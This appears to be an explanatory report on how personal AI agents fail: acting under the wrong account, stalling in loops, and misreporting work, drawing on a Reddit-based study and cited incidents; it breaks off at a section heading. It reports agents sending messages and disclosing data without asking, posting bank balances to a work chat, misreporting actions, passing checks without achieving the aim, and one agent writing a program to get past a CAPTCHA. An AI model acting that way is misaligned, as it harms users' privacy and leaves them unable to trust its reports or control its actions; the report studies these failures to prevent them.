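# When personal AI agents fail: wrong accounts, stalled tasks, handing control back to the user, and honest reporting of errors

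## What personal agents do, and which failures their users report

A personal AI agent is software that carries out tasks for one user through websites, apps and connected accounts. While a chatbot can tell someone which evenings a restaurant has a free table, an agent can book the table and enter it in the calendar. The agent acts in the name of a person or organisation, called the principal, which is usually the user but sometimes an employer or a relative whose account happens to be open. Such agents sometimes act under the wrong identity, get stuck partway through a task, or report work that they did not do.

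Most of the consumer products are only months old. In May, Google announced Gemini Spark, an agent that works in Gmail, Docs and other apps (*The Gemini app becomes more agentic, delivering proactive, 24/7 help*, 2026), and in July it made Spark available to subscribers in Australia (*Introducing Gemini Spark*, 2026). xAI's Grok Bot went into beta on 11 August, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Grok Bot is live* (2026), an outside log of changes to the company's website. In September, Meta introduced Muse, an agent that people message in its own app or in WhatsApp (*Introducing Muse*, 2026). On 29 September, OpenAI introduced dots, "always-on agents" inside ChatGPT, at first for some of its paying subscribers (*ChatGPT release notes*, 2026). Instinct, which users text or phone, was still in private testing when the privacy firm Captain Compliance described it. All five run in the cloud and keep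 working when the user's phone is off, though for Instinct this claim comes from Vellum, a software vendor.

### The agent loop

These agents use the same large language models as chatbots, but, as an Associated Press story carried by Boston 25 News puts it, "they run in a loop". A program calls the model again and again, each time with fresh information about what the previous step did. Suppose a user asks for an appointment at the driver-licensing office:

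1. **Read.** The program gives the model the user's request, a record of the steps so far, and the current web page or some data from a connected service.
2. **Choose.** The model produces a short piece of text that names the next action, such as clicking "Appointments" or typing a postcode.
3. **Act.** The program carries out that action in the browser or the connected service.
4. **Observe.** The program collects whatever came back (a new page, an error, a login form) and adds it to the record.
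5. **Repeat.** The model receives the longer record and chooses again.
6. **Report.** When the model's output amounts to "finished" or "I need something from you", the program halts the loop and shows the user a message.

The bare loop has no check for repeated actions that have the same effect, such as a tenth click that does the same thing as the ninth. A run ends when the model produces a finishing message or when it reaches an outside limit on time, money or steps. An agent is stalled when it keeps running or waiting without getting closer to the goal.

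The agent's final report deserves equal suspicion, because the same model writes it from the record without checking the licensing office's database. If the office's website rejected the form without showing an error, the agent can still report "your appointment is booked."

Makers design agents to stop at some points and ask the user for a decision, information or permission, which is called an escalation. Google says it designed Spark to ask before high-stakes actions such as spending money or sending email, and Meta promises much the same for Muse. Neither company's announcement includes data on how often the agent actually stops.

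### How an agent gets into an account

A credential is anything that proves an identity to a service. Passwords are the most familiar kind. Others include cookies, which are small files a website uses to recognise a browser, and access tokens, which a service issues to a program to use instead of a password. A one-time code is a credential that works only once and for a short time, like the digits a bank texts to a customer who has just typed a password.

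Agents often run into two-factor codes. The reviewer in Creator Economy's *Instinct vs Grok Bot vs ChatGPT vs Hermes* asked Instinct to cancel a Google AI subscription. Instinct first asked for the two-factor code. When that did not work, it asked the reviewer to enter the Google password in a storage vault, and then it canceled the subscription. An agent can sometimes fetch the code itself, but Captain Compliance points out that an agent that pulls a code from Gmail to finish a booking can also read the rest of the inbox.

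A session is the signed-in state that a service keeps for a browser or app after login, which is why webmail opens straight to the inbox the next morning. A connector is a stored link that lets an agent use a service without the website, for example to add a dentist's appointment to a calendar. Connectors' permissions vary, and Meta lets users decide whether Muse may only read their mail or also send it.

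A cloud browser runs on the company's machines instead of the user's, so someone can ask an agent to track a parcel, then switch off their phone and find the answer later. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, when the agent reaches a sign-in page, it pauses and shows the user a secure form. The username and password go directly to the remote browser, and the model does not see them. The session stays open for later tasks until it expires or the user clears the cookies. Hiding the password from the model protects it but does not limit what the agent can do once the session is open.

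The cloud browser does not inherit the sign-ins on the user's own device. According to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*, the desktop app's browser also keeps its own state, while a Chrome extension uses the sessions the user already has open. The same request can therefore run under different accounts depending on which of these the agent uses, which is one way it ends up in the wrong account.

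### Single cases from consumer products

Most published evidence of how the consumer agents fail comes from individual stories. The best documented is that of Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who put Muse in charge of selling a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace in late September 2026. Within a day, a buyer turned up outside his house late at night. Without Robb's knowledge, Muse had accepted an offer, given out his home address, and sent "Yep, I'm here!" from his account when the buyer arrived. Boston 25 News reported that Robb traced the sharing of his address to an "always allow" permission he had granted at the start; he had assumed the agent would still check with him. Muse also appeared to suggest that he would take $100 less than his set minimum for another item, an error Meta acknowledged.

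Other stories concern agents that could not access a website. The Romanian news site HotNews describes a test by The Verge in which an online shop's security system blocked Muse, although the agent had reached the shop shortly before.

A case like Robb's shows that a failure can happen in a released product, but not how often it happens or which failures users encounter most.

### A study of 163,487 Reddit posts

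*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026), from Microsoft Research and Georgia Tech, is the broadest attempt to find out what problems users run into. People delegate in vague, ordinary language, and an instruction like "fix this" leaves the agent to decide how. The researchers call it an agentic delegation failure when the agent uses that discretion in a way the user did not expect. A task can succeed and still count as one if the agent did something along the way that the user would have forbidden. The definition excludes mere incompetence, server outages and general complaints.

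The team analyzed 163,487 posts by 82,951 users in eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026. One researcher read posts from each community until 15 described a failure, and the team drafted a list of failure categories from those 120 posts. They then used a language model, GPT-5.1, to search larger samples for failures the list did not cover, which added six categories for a total of 23. The same model then classified all the posts and found 6,623 separate instances of failure in 4,367 of them.

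| Group | Share of instances | Categories, with number of instances |
|---|---|---|
| Termination and resources | 29.0% | Runs on without progress, 1,017 (15.4%); spends far more than the task warrants, 603 (9.1%); stops before the task is done, 301 (4.5%) |
| Adherence | 26.8% | Breaks an explicit instruction, 863 (13.0%); departs from the expected procedure or agreed plan, 763 (11.5%); makes a plan the user did not want, 117 (1.8%); keeps to a plan that events have overtaken, 35 (0.5%) |
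| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | Misreports its own actions, 679 (10.3%); misstates the condition of files or services, 213 (3.2%); misstates its tools, 204 (3.1%); cites a source wrongly, 52 (0.8%) |
| Limits of authority | 15.7% | Works outside the task, 498 (7.5%); takes a consequential step without asking, 276 (4.2%); gets round a security control, 88 (1.3%); asks needlessly, 81 (1.2%); leaves its assigned role, 52 (0.8%); misuses sub-agents, 42 (0.6%) |
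| Social norms | 6.8% | Sounds surer than it should, 237 (3.6%); gives in to the user against the evidence, 90 (1.4%); flatters or over-apologises, 89 (1.3%); overrates its own work, 33 (0.5%) |
| Exposure of information | 2.5% | Discloses data to people or tools that should not have it, 163 (2.5%) |
| Deceptive optimisation | 1.9% | Passes the check without achieving the aim, 127 (1.9%) |

The largest category, "unbounded or idle execution", is another name for stalling. One user of the coding tool Cursor described an agent that apologised 64 times and tried to stop itself 294 times. False reports of actions (10.3%) include false claims about whether, how or in what order the agent did something. Mittal and colleagues illustrate this category with a scenario, written by a model from real posts, in which a coding agent says it has created one file and updated three others, but the new file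 is empty and the other three are unchanged.

Premature termination (4.5%) means the agent gives up early or hands back unfinished work. It overlaps with false reporting when the agent also says the job is complete. In the researchers' example, an agent says it has finished moving a website to a mobile app, but the user finds screens that lead nowhere.

Complaints about consequential steps taken without asking (4.2%) outnumber complaints about needless questions (1.2%) by more than three to one.

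### Why these are shares of complaints

Stalls made up 15.4% of the failures that the classifier found in these posts. The chance that an agent stalls can't be calculated from this figure, because nobody knows how many tasks the posters gave their agents. The 4,367 failure posts make up 2.7% of the corpus, but that isn't a failure rate either, since it depends on what else people discuss in the forums.

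The mix of complaints can also differ sharply from the mix of failures. Suppose an agent does 1,000 tasks, stalls in 20 of them and gives a false report in 60. Every user notices a stall, but only one in six catches a false report. If everyone who notices complains, the forum receives 20 complaints about stalls and 10 about false reports, so stalls look twice as common as false reports when they are actually a third as common. The 10.3% share for false reports likewise includes only those that someone caught. The three-to-one ratio is weak evidence that agents ask too seldom, for a similar reason: an unneeded question takes one click to answer, so few people post about it.

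Mittal and colleagues used Reddit to find out which kinds of failure exist, and they warn that people post about experiences that are unusual or infuriating. Their survey supports this warning. Across the 23 categories, the ranking by Reddit complaints had almost no correlation with the ranking by how many survey participants had experienced the failure (Spearman's rho = 0.031, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none).

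The classifier that produced these counts also makes errors. In a check against human labels on 95 posts, 95% of the failures it flagged were correct, but it found only 66% of the failures present. It had already flagged most of those posts, so it may miss more than a third of failures across the whole corpus.

Most of these complaints come from users of coding tools. Three communities devoted to such tools (r/ClaudeAI, r/Cursor and r/GithubCopilot) supplied 3,220 of the 4,367 failure posts, or 74%. The researchers looked for communities about administrative work and writing but found only inactive ones with fewer than 100 members. The collection also ends in June 2026, before Muse, dots or Grok Bot had launched and only weeks after Google announced Spark. The failure categories probably apply to personal agents too, since a booking agent runs the same loop as a coding agent, but the proportions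 may differ. For example, stalls were most prominent in communities of people who run models on their own hardware. The researchers suspect that small home set-ups are the reason, and Muse users have no such set-up.

Over the 18 months, the share of complaints about adherence, such as ignored instructions, fell from 31.4% to 20.7%, while the share about termination and resources rose by about 0.6 percentage points a month. The researchers suggest that models got better at following instructions and that users responded by delegating longer jobs, which give agents more chances to waste time. That is plausible, but because shares must add up to 100%, a fall in the share of adherence complaints raises the combined share of the others even if agents stall no more than before.

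### What 73 experienced users had met

The team surveyed 73 people in July and August 2026. Each participant read short scenarios for five of the 23 failure categories and said whether each failure had ever happened to them, how serious it was and how easy it was to notice. Between 14 and 17 people rated each category.

Participants recognized more kinds of failure after reading scenarios than they recalled unprompted. Before seeing any scenario, they described a time when an agent had let them down, and only 36 of the 73 described a specific delegation failure. Those accounts covered 14 of the 23 categories. After they read the scenarios, every category had at least one participant who had experienced it. A company that relies on users to volunteer their bad experiences will miss many of them.

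Of the 17 people who rated idle execution, 11 had experienced it. With so few raters, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly 41% to 83%. The figure counts people who have ever had an agent stall, so it doesn't measure how often tasks stall. The most widely experienced failure was an agent giving in to the user against the evidence (15 of 17), and the least was exposure of information (1 of 14).

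Participants generally expected the types of failure they judged more serious to be harder to notice (rho = -0.61 across the 23 categories). They rated both false reports of actions and consequential steps taken without permission as serious and hard to spot. They rated needless questions near the bottom for severity, at 1.93 on a scale from 1 to 5, and premature termination at 2.35. If this pattern holds in use, a user who watches for visible trouble will mainly catch the less serious mistakes.

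Some of the -0.61 correlation between severity and noticeability may come from people rating failures they had only imagined. Of the 365 ratings, 178 came from people who had never experienced the failure in question. They rated failures as more serious than people with experience did, by 0.60 points where they thought the failure could happen to them and by 0.84 where they did not. They also tended to rate failures as harder to notice. Categories that few participants had experienced therefore have a larger share of these ratings, which raise the category's average severity and lower its average noticeability. The published analysis of category averages does not separate this effect from a real link between severity and noticeability.

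Participants were also very different from typical consumers. About 45% worked in software engineering and 32% in research, most used agents daily, and the researchers had picked them for their experience. Many had routines that an ordinary consumer would lack. One had stopped trusting the agent's summary of its changes and now inspected the actual changes before accepting any. Participants who described a response to false reports tended to check the work by hand, whereas they responded to failures of authority by cutting the agent's permissions.

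### Where research has and has not gone

Mittal and colleagues also asked whether researchers study the failures that users encounter. For each category of failure, they looked for seven signs of an established field, such as a much-cited founding paper, a shared benchmark or a regular workshop. They also graded how close the work came to agents acting for a real user. If anything, research was less mature in the categories that more raters had experienced (rho = -0.46). Only 20 of the 214 items they found dealt with an agent acting on someone's behalf and judged against that person's expectations.

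One rater in 14 had experienced exposure of information, a problem that has a founding paper, a survey of the field, benchmarks and a workshop. The researchers think it deserves this attention because a leak can do severe harm even if it is rare, and they do not argue that funding should simply follow complaints. They also acknowledge that their search, which AI agents carried out, will have missed some work.

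Even so, a faulty search is unlikely to explain the gap for stalls. The team found three papers on detecting or preventing them, none of which studied an agent working for a user. The field has no standard term for the problem. One paper uses "infinite agentic loop", another "semantic livelock", and others "agent loops", so a search for any one term will miss the papers that use the rest.

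## How an agent ends up in the wrong account

None of the 23 categories in Mittal and colleagues' study specifically covers agents acting under the wrong identity, so the study gives no share of complaints for this failure. The evidence consists of post-mortems, bug reports, product documentation and press stories about individual users, none of which shows how often it happens.

An agent can end up in the wrong account in any of the ways described below without causing a visible error. A service checks whether a credential is valid, so it accepts a valid credential for the wrong account. The page loads or the message is sent, and the program records a success in the agent's record as usual. An agent that reacts only to error messages will keep working in the wrong account.

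### Several sessions in one browser profile

A browser profile stores a browser's cookies, saved passwords and history. Many people use one profile for everything, with their personal and work mailboxes both open. Suppose a user asks an agent with access to such a profile to send a signed lease to the landlord. The agent opens the webmail site and sees an inbox, a button for writing a message and, in the corner, a small picture or initial. The user did not say which account to use, so the agent assumes the open inbox is the right one, even if the site opened the work mailbox only because the user read it last. Clicking the picture or initial before writing would have shown the account's address.

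In *Delegated personal agents*, James Alcorn (2026) reports this failure in a real agent that works, often unattended, in one person's accounts. He attributes it to web identity being "ambient session state", which means the agent acts as whoever has an open session in the browser. The agent has no standard way to declare whom it means to act for.

An agent can read the address to see which account is open and still not know whether it is the one the user meant. Alcorn's agent also came across services where the same person had a free personal account and a paid work account, and it could not tell which held a given subscription without searching receipts and billing history.

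Alcorn writes as a practitioner. He anonymises the people and services involved and gives no counts. He drafted the text with help from an AI agent, though he says he read it in full and vouches for it.

### "Continue with" buttons

Many websites let people log in with an account from another service, through a button such as "Continue with Google". The button sends the browser to an identity provider, the company that confirms who the user is. If the browser already has an open session with the provider, and the user has approved the website before, the provider can send the browser straight back without showing a form, so the agent clicks once and gets a signed-in page.

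Alcorn found that when several sessions are open, such a button "can silently land on the wrong identity", for example the work account instead of the personal one. The agent assumes it got the login it asked for.

The mistake may then show up as missing records. An agent returning a pair of shoes opens the shop's order history under the user's work identity, which has no purchases there, and finds it empty. It accurately reports that it found no order, and the user may conclude that the shop has lost the purchase. The agent could catch the error by checking the account details first on the page that loads after the redirect.

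### A connector tied to an old login

An agent sees a connector as a tool with a name like "Slack" or "Calendar". The name usually doesn't identify the connected account, so the agent assumes it is the user's current one. That assumption can be wrong after the user changes jobs or gets a new login.

A user of the coding tool Cursor, running a version from November 2025, described such a case in *Security Incident*, a thread on Cursor's forum. The user had connected a personal Cursor account to their company's Linear, a project-tracking service, and later received a corporate Cursor account. They disconnected Slack and Linear and tried to reconnect both under the corporate account, but Slack returned an error. New cloud agents, which are coding agents that run on Cursor's machines, kept appearing in the personal account.

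Cursor's staff asked which account each connection used and traced the problem to a connection the user had not changed. Cloud agents need access to GitHub, a service that stores code. The user's personal GitHub account was registered to a personal email address, and Cursor's software assigned the agents to that identity. The staff called this a bug and passed it to the engineers.

Gumloop, a platform for building agents, has a help page for connectors that keep using an old account after the user has signed in again. To fix this, the user must revoke the old connection, connect again with the right account and attach the new connection to the agent, because adding it to the general list is not enough. The page also tells the user to check that the agent's menu points to the new account. Gumloop probably wouldn't maintain such a page for a single incident, though it gives no figures.

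Checking the account only when the user connects it would miss these errors, because the link was correct at that point. The program has to query the service at the start of each task to find out which account the connector opens.

### The fallback that belonged to someone else

Bob is an autonomous agent that runs around the clock and posts on Twitter as @TimeToBuildBob. Its blog has a first-person post-mortem, *When Your Agent Tweets from the Wrong Account* (2026), with code and a timeline. No outside party has confirmed the details, but they are unusually complete.

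Bob's program logged in through OAuth 2.0, a standard for issuing access tokens. The tokens expired every two hours and renewal sometimes failed, so the program could fall back on tokens from the older version 1.0a, which do not expire. Every 30 minutes, the program checked its login, read the timeline and mentions, and posted whatever had been approved.

On 25 March 2026 a token expired, the renewal failed and the program fell back on its stored 1.0a tokens, as designed. Those tokens belonged to Erik, Bob's creator, who had probably set them up for testing early in the project. Twitter accepted them, and the program logged the account name, @ErikBjare, but nobody was reading the log. The next automatically approved reply went out from Erik's personal account.

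Erik noticed on the afternoon of 27 March, when he saw a tweet he had not written and asked, "Wtf, did you just reply from my account?" Within five minutes the agent had found the cause, disabled the tokens and stopped the posting loop. Twenty minutes later it submitted a change to the code. By then the wrong login had been active for about two days and had produced at least one tweet.

The post-mortem lists three conditions that had to coincide: someone had stored the wrong tokens, the main login failed, and no code checked that the account was the intended one. The program treated any successful login as proof that it had logged in as Bob. It already had the information needed to catch the error, but in a line of text that had no effect on what it did next.

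The repair makes that line take effect. A short function compares the username Twitter returns with the expected one, and if they differ, it prints a warning and shuts the program down. The function runs after each of the three login methods and in a script that runs before every posting cycle. According to Bob, the check needs no extra request to Twitter because the program was already fetching the username.

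The repair has two weaknesses. First, it compares usernames, which people can change. It would have been better to compare numeric user IDs, since the stored token began with Erik's. Second, the expected username can come from the program's settings, as the tokens do. If someone copied another account's complete settings over Bob's, the expected username and the tokens could change together, and the check would pass.

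### Right credentials, wrong audience

Shane Mac, a start-up chief executive in Nashville, had used Grok Bot since August without trouble, according to a Wall Street Journal story carried by Mint. He had set up two agents. "Personal CFO" had read-only access to his bank accounts, and "Chief of Staff" was linked to his company's chat service, Slack.

Then an employee warned Mac about a message in the team's Slack and sent him a screenshot. Mac's personal agent had posted the balances of his checking and savings accounts, construction costs for a house, and recurring charges for Netflix and car insurance. When Mac demanded an explanation, the agent replied, "That's on me. Wrong audience for personal cash—period."

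The agent had confused chat groups with similar names. Mac wrote afterwards that it had "handled an ambiguous instruction badly", and said the Grok Bot team told him they had fixed the problem. It is unclear from the story how the agent with the bank link could reach the company's Slack. Mac thought he had kept his personal and work agents apart, but giving them separate names did not isolate their data.

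A check like Bob's would not have helped here, because the bank accounts were Mac's and the Slack workspace was his company's. Read-only access to the bank stopped the agent from moving money, but not from reading the balances and posting them somewhere else.

The agent assumed it had the right group because the name closely resembled the one in its instructions. Before sending, its program could have looked up the group's permanent identifier and checked its member list against the people Mac allowed to see his finances. A list of employees would have been a reason to stop even if the name had matched exactly.

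Agents can also confuse individual contacts who share a name. In the same story, Shalini Dinesh let Muse organise her son's birthday party. Two invited children had the same first name, and Muse merged them on the guest list and recorded only one as coming. Dinesh caught the error when she checked the list. Muse had already texted each parent, so it could have used their phone numbers to tell the children apart.

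### Checking the identity before acting

These cases suggest a routine that a personal agent can follow whenever it works in someone's account:

1. At the start, settle whose account the task concerns and record it, with the service and the account's identifier. If two accounts fit the request, ask the user.
2. Read the identity from the service itself, on the account page or through a request that returns the account's details. A connector's label or the agent's own earlier notes are no substitute.
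3. Compare identifiers that stay the same, such as a numeric user ID. Display names are useless for this purpose, because a person's private and work accounts often carry the same one.
4. Repeat the comparison after every login, redirect, token renewal and switch to a fallback, and again just before any step that is hard to reverse.
5. If the identities differ, do nothing further in that account. Return to the login or tell the user, but do not try whatever other credentials happen to be available.

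Wherever possible, the program around the model should make the comparison. A model told to verify the account may skip the step or misread the page, but a program can block the "send" or "pay" action until two stored values match. Bob's program works this way, shutting down and leaving the model nothing to decide.

Repeated account checks matter because tabs in the same browser profile share cookies. A user who logs in to a work account in one tab can change the account the agent is using in another, minutes after the agent checked it.

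Repeating the check also takes time, and a check that stops the agent too easily will interrupt the user needlessly. A mail agent that only reads newsletters can check once, at the start. An agent about to send money or publish a post has reason to check again, because a mistake may be difficult to undo.

### What OpenID Connect can and cannot settle

Many "continue with" buttons use OpenID Connect, a standard built on OAuth 2.0. The website or app that requests the login, called the client, asks another service, called the provider, to confirm who has logged in. The provider replies with an ID token, a signed record of the login.

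The OpenID Foundation's *OpenID Connect Core 1.0* requires every ID token to contain an issuer (`iss`), which identifies the provider, and a subject identifier (`sub`), which identifies the user at that provider. The provider must never reassign a subject identifier to another user. Two providers could use the same subject identifier for different users, so the client has to compare the issuer and subject together. The standard also forbids clients from relying on email addresses being unique.

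Several other parts of the standard influence which account logs in:

| Part of the standard | What it does | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| `login_hint` | Tells the provider which email address or other login the user might use | The provider decides whether to use the hint |
| `prompt=select_account` | Asks the provider to let the user choose an account; the provider must return an error if it gets no choice | Somebody still has to choose correctly |
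| `id_token_hint` | Sends back an earlier ID token; the provider must return an error if that user does not log in | The earlier login must have been the right one |
| Request for a particular `sub` | Forbids the provider to answer for any other user, even one with an open session | Providers need not support the general parameter for such requests |

A provider doesn't have to follow `login_hint`, so it can receive the personal address and still log in the work account. If the client requests a specific subject identifier and the provider supports such requests, a mismatch makes the login fail. An agent's maker can therefore save the issuer and subject when the user first sets up a connector and require the same pair at every later login. A wrong account then causes an error that the agent can detect.

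The standard requires a second comparison when a client fetches the user's name or email address separately. The client must check that the reply has the same subject identifier as the ID token, and must discard the details if it doesn't. Otherwise, the client could use details that belong to a different user, for instance if an attacker has swapped the access token.

The client makes all of these requests, so an agent can't always use them. When an agent uses a mail connector, software from the agent's maker can be the client and can request whatever it needs. When an agent clicks a shop's login button, the shop is the client and decides whether the provider shows an account chooser. In the common authorization code flow, the provider also sends the ID token directly to the shop's server, so an agent in the browser never sees the subject identifier and has to rely on what the shop's account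 page displays.

An account chooser is designed for a person to use. When an agent uses it instead, it helps only if the agent already knows which account the task requires. If the provider also asks for a code or a password, the user may have to step in.

A login also proves identity only at the moment it happens. According to the standard, an ID token's expiry time is unrelated to how long the website session lasts. Even an exact match on issuer and subject does not show which account holds a subscription, or whether a Slack group should see a bank balance.

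These fields also don't show who is acting. In *Fixing Auth for Personal AI Agents*, Haldar distinguishes delegation, where a service can tell that an agent is acting for a person, from impersonation, where the service records every action as the person's own. An agent that logs in with the user's password is impersonating the user. Haldar proposes that identity providers add an "actor" field to access tokens, so that a mail service could identify both the account and the agent using it. The service could then let the agent read mail but not delete the account.

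Such a field would help someone trace a mistake but would not necessarily prevent one. If Erik's tokens had carried it, Twitter could have recorded Bob as the actor and Erik as the account holder, but the tweet would still have appeared under Erik's name. Alcorn's proposal comes closer to preventing the mistake. The agent states which identity it intends to use, and the provider uses it instead of the session's default. He concedes that this needs the providers' support and adds a step, and that existing extensions of OAuth may already cover part of it.

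### An example with a personal and a work account

Helen has a personal and a work account with the same identity provider, and she is signed in to both in the browser her agent uses. She asks the agent to cancel her subscription to a photo-editing service. She pays for an individual plan herself and also administers her team's plan at work.

The agent searches Helen's two mailboxes and finds a receipt for each plan. "My subscription" could mean either, so it asks which one she wants to cancel. She chooses the individual plan. The program records the provider, her personal address and the subject identifier of her personal account, which it has from setting up the mail connector.

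The agent clicks the "continue with" button on the photo service's website. The provider finds both sessions and returns the work account without prompting for a choice. The next page shows "Hi Helen", as it would for either account, and a button to cancel the plan.

Before the program allows that click, the agent opens the account settings, which show Helen's work address. The subject identifier went to the photo service's server and does not appear on the page, so the program has to compare email addresses. An address is weaker proof of identity than a subject identifier, but a different address is enough reason to stop. If the agent had relied on the greeting, it could have cancelled the plan that all of Helen's colleagues use.

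The agent signs out of the photo service and tries again. Signing out may not be enough, because it can leave the session with the identity provider open, and the button may bring back the work account. The agent looks for an option to use another account, or starts a separate browser profile that contains only Helen's personal login. If neither works, it asks her to log in.

Once the settings page shows the personal address, the agent chooses to cancel, and the photo service redirects it to a payment company's billing page. That page shows the individual plan and the last four digits of a card. The program checks both against the receipt in Helen's personal mailbox and lets the agent confirm the cancellation only after they match.

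### When data seem to come from another user

In the cases so far, the agent entered an account it should not have used for the task. Users sometimes suspect something worse, that the provider has mixed up its customers and shown them a stranger's information. In November 2026, Reuters reported on internal posts by Meta employees who feared this had happened with Muse. The Straits Times published the story as *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface*.

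One employee regularly received messages from Muse about fishing weather and tides. A message then included two bank updates, $2,722.58 at Capital One and $5,899.57 at Charles Schwab. He wrote that he had never shared a bank account with Muse or discussed banking with it, and he feared it was sending him other people's data. Colleagues reported messages about a childcare request they had not made and products they had not ordered.

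Meta's spokesperson, Daniel Roberts, called the examples "isolated incidents". He said many of the apparent mix-ups were hallucinations, meaning the model had made up the information, and that Meta had already dealt with them. Reuters could not establish whether the data Muse showed its users was real or invented.

Meta also tells users that each agent runs in its own virtual machine, a simulated computer separate from everyone else's. That makes some kinds of leak less likely, but data could still leak through a fault in a system that all the agents share, such as one that delivers their messages. A member of the Muse team had described a similar report in late September as a temporary glitch that was fixed the same day, but the employee's post about the bank balances came later. Meta told Ars Technica that its employees use different versions of Muse from the public, so their experience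 may not match that of ordinary users.

Exact figures are no proof of a leak, because a language model can produce $2,722.58 as easily as "about $2,700". Asking the agent where the figures came from does not settle the matter either. Consider two ways in which the fishing message could have arisen:

- A storage fault places a stranger's balance in the text that the program gives the model, and the model repeats it.
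- The text contains no balance, and the model generates one.

The user receives the same message in both cases, and it becomes part of the record. When he asks about it, the model writes a plausible answer from this record, with no separate log of how it produced its earlier sentences. In either case, "I mixed in someone else's conversation" would be a plausible reply to a worried customer. Even after a real leak, the stray text may not include its owner's name, so the model could not identify whose it was.

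An apparent admission by Muse is therefore hard to interpret. According to UA.News' *Meta employees report possible Muse access to Signal chats*, a summary of the Ars Technica and Reuters coverage, Muse offered to write to a seller about collecting a coffee table. It then acknowledged to a Meta employee that it had drawn on a conversation that was probably not the employee's. The employee called it "not my conversation". The admission is consistent with a leak, but a model could also produce it after inventing the table.

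An earlier case involving Google's Gemini shows how convincing an invented source can be. Investor.bg's *Изкуственият интелект става все по-умен, а да хванеш грешките му*, a Bulgarian retelling of a Wall Street Journal story, reports that Chad Olson was driving home when Gemini told him about a family gathering in his calendar that he did not remember entering. He asked for a summary of his recent email, and Gemini described requests from two women he didn't know, Priscilla for rum and whisky and Shirley for chocolate bars. When Olson asked which account the messages came from, Gemini gave an email address that was not his.

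This looked like a leak from another customer's mailbox. Google investigated and said the account was not active and the people who had supposedly written did not exist. Gemini had also made up the address it gave as its source. Google based its answer on its own records, which Olson could not inspect.

For Muse, the most direct evidence would be the stored record of the exact text the model received before it wrote about the bank balances. If the two figures appear there, engineers can trace where they came from, and if they don't, the model made them up. In its reported replies, Meta mentioned fabricated Bitcoin balances in some of the false reports, but it did not go through the cases one by one as Google did with Olson's. A user who receives such a message can help by keeping its wording and time, which an investigator needs to find the right record.

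The information can also be real and belong to the user, but come from access that the user has forgotten or never knew about. Another Meta employee was alarmed when Muse reminded her to answer her sister on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. A colleague discovered that Muse had permission by default to read notifications on Android phones. Reuters, Signal and the AI Now Institute, a research group, reproduced the access on an Android phone, where Muse took the message text from the notifications rather than from Signal itself.

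An agent can also keep copies of a user's data after the user disconnects an account. The AI Incident Database records the case of Claire Vo, a founder of AI products, who disconnected the assistant Instinct from her Google account. Three hours later it summarised her email. The connector was off, but Instinct had kept copies of messages for later searches. Reports indicated that the newest email was older than the disconnection, which points to stored copies rather than continued access to her mailbox.

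## How an agent stalls, and how it can tell that it has

An agent can stall even after logging in to the right account. Stalls were among the most widely experienced failures in Mittal and colleagues' survey of users, but the category covers situations that look different on screen and need different remedies. The agent may be waiting for something that will not come, repeating an action that has no effect, or moving between pages without getting closer to the goal. It may also have stopped without telling the user.

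### Waiting for something that will not come

Suppose an agent is renewing a parking permit. It fills in three pages of a form, but by the time it clicks "Continue", the council's website has ended the session. Some sites then show a login page, while others leave the form in place with a loading wheel that never stops. In a screenshot, that wheel looks the same as the one on a slow page, so the agent waits, receives the same screenshot and waits again. An agent can also stall when a site texts a one-time code to the user's phone and the agent stays on the code-entry page until the code expires.

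CAPTCHAs, the tests that websites use to keep programs out, also block agents. In a sample of 26 failed runs by Claude Sonnet 4.6 from *ClawBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday tasks on live websites, eight involved an anti-bot system and five got stuck at login or signup. On PayPal, the agent recognized the CAPTCHA but still failed. On Overleaf, a site for writing documents, it used part of its budget to write a program to solve the CAPTCHA. Trying again can sometimes work, since a model that could read images passed 64% of its CAPTCHA attempts in *AgentBay* (2025).

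Other obstacles go away by themselves. *WAREX* (2025) tests agents with temporary faults, such as a server that returns "503 Service Unavailable", and treats refreshing the page and trying again as the right response. To tell a temporary fault from a permanent block, an agent needs information that a screenshot may lack, such as the error code or how long ago the page last changed.

*OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) tested agents on 108 computer tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. Waiting made up 13.9% of the agents' actions, though some of the waits must have been necessary because pages and programs take time to load.

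### Repeating an action without effect

A "Next" button may stay inactive until the user ticks a box further down the page. The agent clicks the button, gets back an identical screenshot and clicks again. Clicks can also fail because an element moves. In a booking task in *OSWorld 2.0*, a pop-up kept moving while the model chose its action, so the click landed where the close button had been.

*BrowserForge* (2026) sorted 100 runs of a web agent on live sites by outcome. Only 11 ended properly. In 29, the agent clicked the same spot at least four times while the page stayed the same. The agent used a small open model with 4 billion parameters, so commercial products may get stuck this way less often.

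If an action leaves the page unchanged, the model has little reason to choose a different one. *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026) suggests this as a cause of the loops a model fell into while working on a mechanical puzzle. A failed move leaves the puzzle as it was, so the model's next input contains nothing new to prompt a different move.

Agents repeat themselves more when they lose details of their earlier steps. This can happen when a task's record grows too long for the model, because the program often replaces older steps with a summary. Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *DeLoop*, using Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on tasks it solved by calling functions instead of clicking through a browser. They counted a loop whenever the model repeated an earlier call and got the same result. Loops occurred in 29.0% of runs with the full record and 57.3% of runs with summaries.

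The team then rebuilt 300 records and made two versions of each, one with the latest completed call and its result and one without. The model immediately repeated the call in 3.3% of samples when the record included it and in 48.8% when the record left it out. But lost memory can't be the whole explanation, because the model also looped in 29.0% of runs with nothing removed.

Across six models, 59.5% of looping runs failed, compared with 33.4% of the others. Hard tasks may explain some of that gap by causing both loops and failures. Chen and colleagues also trained the models on their own runs to prefer the action that had eventually broken a loop. In Qwen3-8B, this cut the share of looping runs from 57.3% to 6.1% and the average number of steps from 15 to under 5, but the success rate rose only from 25.1% to 25.9%. For that model, loops mostly wasted time on tasks it would have failed anyway.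 The success rate of the larger Qwen3-32B rose from 37.7% to 44.8%.

Other measurements use different definitions, so their percentages are not comparable. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) found repetition, defined as making the same call at least three turns in a row, in 12.4% of one model's runs and 28.9% of another's. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) calls such repetition "livelock" and reports rates from 0% to 100%, but two of its three scenario groups contain only one run per model.

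### Moving between pages without getting closer

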